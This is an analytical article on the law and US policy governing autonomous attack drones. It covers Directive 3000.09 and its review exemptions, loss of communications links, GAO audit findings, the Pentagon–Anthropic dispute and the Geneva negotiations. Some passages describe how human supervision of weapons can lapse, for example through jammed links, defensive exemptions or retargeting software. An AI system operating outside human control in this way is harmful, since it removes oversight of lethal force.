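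The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. If an attacker doubts whether a person is a civilian, the treaty requires the attacker to presume that the person is one. The treaty does not specify how clear a supervisor's image must be, but she is in doubt if a weak link leaves it too blurred to distinguish a launcher from a timber lorry. The software's label resolves that doubt only if she has good reason to trust it for that type of vehicle in those lighting conditions.

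Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Nobody can judge this from the target alone, because the same launcher may stand in an empty field or outside a school. The supervisor needs to see the launcher's surroundings, which drop out of the camera's narrowing view as the drone dives. She also needs to know how much destroying the launcher matters that day, which is information the commander may have but the drone lacks.

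The third principle, precautions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. If a supervisor first sees a bus when the drone is 30 metres from impact, she cannot stop the strike in time and does not break any rule by failing to do so.

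The duty to cancel an attack is hard to apply to a drone with a weak link. If the link is down, nobody can learn that the attack should be cancelled, so an army could seem to meet the duty by staying ignorant. The duty to choose suitable weapons largely prevents this. If a commander has one drone that he can recall and another that he can't, and both could do the job, he should be able to explain why he sent the second. He may have a good reason, such as a jammer that would have stopped the first. Even then, he has to check more before launch because he can do less afterwards.

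None of this amounts to a rule that every weapon must have a link, or artillery would be illegal too.

### Senior review and its exemptions

American policy adds an approval process. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that three senior officials approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

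Among other things, they have to verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that tests have covered an enemy's likely countermeasures. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. The process starts again if the weapon's software, targets or intended surroundings later change substantially.

Four kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no autonomous mode;
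- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or mass attacks, provided that they target objects and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive therefore makes some weapons harder to approve but does not ban any class of weapon.

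It is hard to tell how demanding the review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, that no weapon had been required to go through it. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon outside the exemptions. In August 2023 another official said the process had started but he could not discuss it because the details were classified.

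The directive requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off, but it also provides for autonomous weapons that nobody supervises. Writers sometimes overstate what it requires. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), for example, describes the directive as requiring, in practice, that commanders and operators keep the ability to intervene and override when necessary.

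### The missing rule on lost communications

The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and attack anything an operator had not already selected. The 2023 text has no such clause. It mentions "communications degradation" only in a list of possible causes of failure, which was already in the 2012 text, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

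The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon preserves much of the old rule. A weapon programmed to look for a new lorry when its link drops is not semi-autonomous, and it needs senior review unless another exemption applies.

The two versions of the directive differ when a weapon does something its makers did not intend. Suppose a drone loses its communications link and loses track of its target, a lorry, and its tracker then settles on a similar-looking one. The old clause required designers to prevent this. Under the current text, they can argue that they intended the drone to attack only the chosen lorry, and that the mistake is a failure whose likelihood they must minimise. The directive defines minimising as reducing the risk to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's aims. It adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

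Another clause requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator. If the link is down, it cannot get that input, so it must end the attack. A weapon that can still keep within its limits does not have to stop, so a drone that is still inside its permitted area with ten minutes left may carry on without a link.

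### An update that has not appeared

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the 2023 policy by 3 September. There is no public sign that the defence secretary has issued a new text. The department may have missed the deadline or withheld the new text. Until it publishes one, outsiders can apply only the 2023 policy.

The memorandum gives little indication of what will change. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An army could hardly meet that definition with a drone that has no receiver, unless corrective action can include switching off later drones. But the memorandum also orders faster adoption and criticises "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations, a phrase that could easily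 cover senior review.

Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change. Senator Gallego (2026), however, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what protections would accompany any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

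In April 2026 the department approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets, which it has not published. Bloomberg reporters saw it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their account. The doctrine describes present practice as human-in-the-loop and foresees a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is on-the-loop control. It says future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", without specifying which decisions count as critical. That reply can be consistent with the doctrine's forecast, because the official was describing present practice.

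The department is meanwhile building an organisation to use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a 30 November memo sets deadlines for a new four-star command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and maintain cheap uncrewed forces on a large scale. The memo's published milestones cover the commander's nomination, careers in robotics and authority to buy equipment, but not the directive.

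Congress may also act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports a committee's approval of such rules, which is a first step but does not make them law.

### What the auditors found

The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's Responsible AI strategy. In a report of 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined whether that strategy was being carried out.

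GAO found that 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division responsible had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The council meant to resolve problems between departments did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the Pentagon told the auditors they had difficulties during that time that more collaboration might have eased. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* puts the number of reported uses of AI across the department at 378, or 126 for each person in the division.

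The auditors also questioned officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after it entered use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. This is less worrying, because a team that found no risks might not have looked for them.

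Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The GAO's Alissa Czyz also pointed out that the principles are only a memo. But the directive requires officials to confirm, before an autonomous weapon enters service, that a system is in place to monitor changes in its surroundings and use. If any of those three projects is such a weapon, an answer of "don't know" will not meet that requirement. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations on staffing and on the council, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

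### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon also clashed with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over who sets the limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough to power them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company accept any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, President Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and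 Anthropic sued. By 1 October a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The Pentagon has the stronger case on who should decide, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier, though Anthropic has the stronger case on what its model can do because it knows the model best. The effect on drones is unclear, because the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon.

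NSPM-11 supports the Pentagon's position by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. The clause does not mention communications networks, but a supplier can take away control just as effectively by slowing a drone's data link, as happened to Ukraine's Starshield terminals in October.

### What other governments mean by human control

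Almost every government says people must stay in charge of weapons, but governments mean different things by this. According to the Lieber Institute article, more than 70 states at the Geneva talks in March 2026 supported a binding standard of human control or of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

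The United States argues that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, that a fixed standard would hamper its forces against enemies who ignored it, and that commanders remain accountable in any case. It also says that a gun defending a ship against drones may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city. It is right about the gun, but that is a reason to set different standards for different weapons rather than to have none. The law of war does require judgement, but it doesn't specify how much a supervisor has to see or for how long, and the other states want to settle this.

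Britain's position is closer to the American one than its wording suggests. In its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence asked for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepted that this might mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. A British commander could therefore argue that a drone without a communications link meets the policy, if they had chosen its area and targets carefully.

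China supports a ban on only a very small group of autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, nobody intervenes at any point during the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they keep learning by themselves beyond what people expect. Few armies would want a weapon with all five. The drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for remote control, but there is no evidence that they learned in flight, so on a strict reading the ban would not cover them.

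Russia accepted the need for human control in a 2019 paper but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. Russia counts setting a weapon's parameters as control, so its acceptance commits it to very little.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) seeks the strictest rules. In a statement quoted by the Turkish outlet Anews, it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Under the restrictions it set out in 2021, autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as air-defence radars but not ordinary lorries. They should be used only where there are no civilians, within limits of time and area, and under supervision that allows someone to step in.

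### The Geneva text

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and booby traps. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a new instrument and adopted a text on 4 September 2026.

Drafts from 2025 characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human user intervening. This resembles the American definition and probably excludes a drone that only steers itself to a lorry its pilot has marked.

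Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement that Bonnie Docherty delivered three days before the adoption, describes the paragraph on human judgement and control as it then stood. It had four main elements:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical;
- limits on the scale of an operation, its targets, time and area, and the number of attacks;
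- assurances that only a human can change the targets and the mission's parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

The third could be a problem for software already in use. Software like that of the Swedish ALMA drone may switch in mid-flight from one vehicle to a higher-scoring one. This breaks the rule if "targets" means particular vehicles, because the software has changed the target. If the word means types of vehicle, the software has only worked through a list that people wrote. Negotiators would have to choose between these readings, and makers of such drones would prefer the second.

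In that last week, states were still arguing over single words. Docherty asked them to add "human" to both "judgment" and "control", so that nobody could later claim that software was exercising either one. She also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft lacked, but she was willing to leave that for later negotiations. She urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one. Her statement came before the adoption, so it is a better guide to the draft than to the wording that states accepted.

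### Two more years

The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with this work. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. On 21 November the conference instead agreed that experts would "elaborate" a possible instrument over two years, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts will also recommend what legal force it should have, and a binding protocol remains an option.

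The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thorneycroft, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, both called the mandate a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu admitted that it could be viewed positively or negatively, since the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement in 2026. The campaign Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

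The supporters have a point, because until now the experts had only been preparing elements of an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a text in 2028 as easily as in 2026, and the new mandate gives neither Russia nor the United States a reason to change its position.

States that want a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention, as governments did after similar delays with the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto, supported a resolution calling for negotiations. A treaty made this way would bind only the states that join it, and the countries that build the most drones would probably stay out, as the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both earlier treaties.

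### Three designs under the rules

The table applies the American directive and the ICRC's proposals to three drone systems that hunt vehicles on a road. In the first, a pilot connected through a relay picks the lorry and software steers the dive. In the second, a mothership's drones select lorries themselves, but a supervisor can veto each attack. In the third, a mothership releases drones that nobody can contact.

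| Design | American class | Senior review | ICRC proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with a relay | Semi-autonomous | No | No ban, because a person selects the target |
| Supervised swarm | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, twice | Strict limits; a ban if it hunts people or is unpredictable |
| Drones without a link | Autonomous | Yes, twice | Fails the demand for supervision; a ban if it hunts people or is unpredictable |

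The second design can easily change class. If the supervisor has to approve each lorry, and the drones have no other mode, they are semi-autonomous and exempt from the review. If the mothership releases interceptors to protect itself from enemy drones, they may attack without the supervisor's approval and still avoid the review, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects. Both exemptions make sense, but they give a manufacturer a reason to present a new swarm as defensive. If a unit later sent it to hunt lorries without the specific approval the directive requires, the department would have to notice.

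A jammed link does not by itself change the swarm's class, which depends on how its makers designed it. But officials approve a weapon for particular surroundings and expected countermeasures. If they approved the swarm because tests showed a working veto, a commander who wants to fly it where he knows the enemy will block that veto is probably outside the approval. The directive would then require a new review. That seems to be the directive's best remaining protection against a supervised weapon becoming an unsupervised one, and it depends on someone having recorded how good the link had to be.

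The third design could also be exempt from review if the drone can only attack the particular target its planner selects, such as a parked bomber chosen by a GOGOL-M crew, because it would then arguably be semi-autonomous. If it can also ambush any passing convoy, it needs approval however its crew use it. The Geneva draft's requirement for an ability to deactivate the weapon would be harder to meet, unless the final wording allows a timer that shuts the drone down.

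The law of war can give a different answer from either set of rules. A drone without a link may lawfully attack the bomber, because aircraft on a military airfield are lawful targets and civilians are rarely near them. A pilot with a relay, a clear picture and a working abort button commits a war crime if she knowingly flies her drone into a family's car, even though the drone never needed a senior review.
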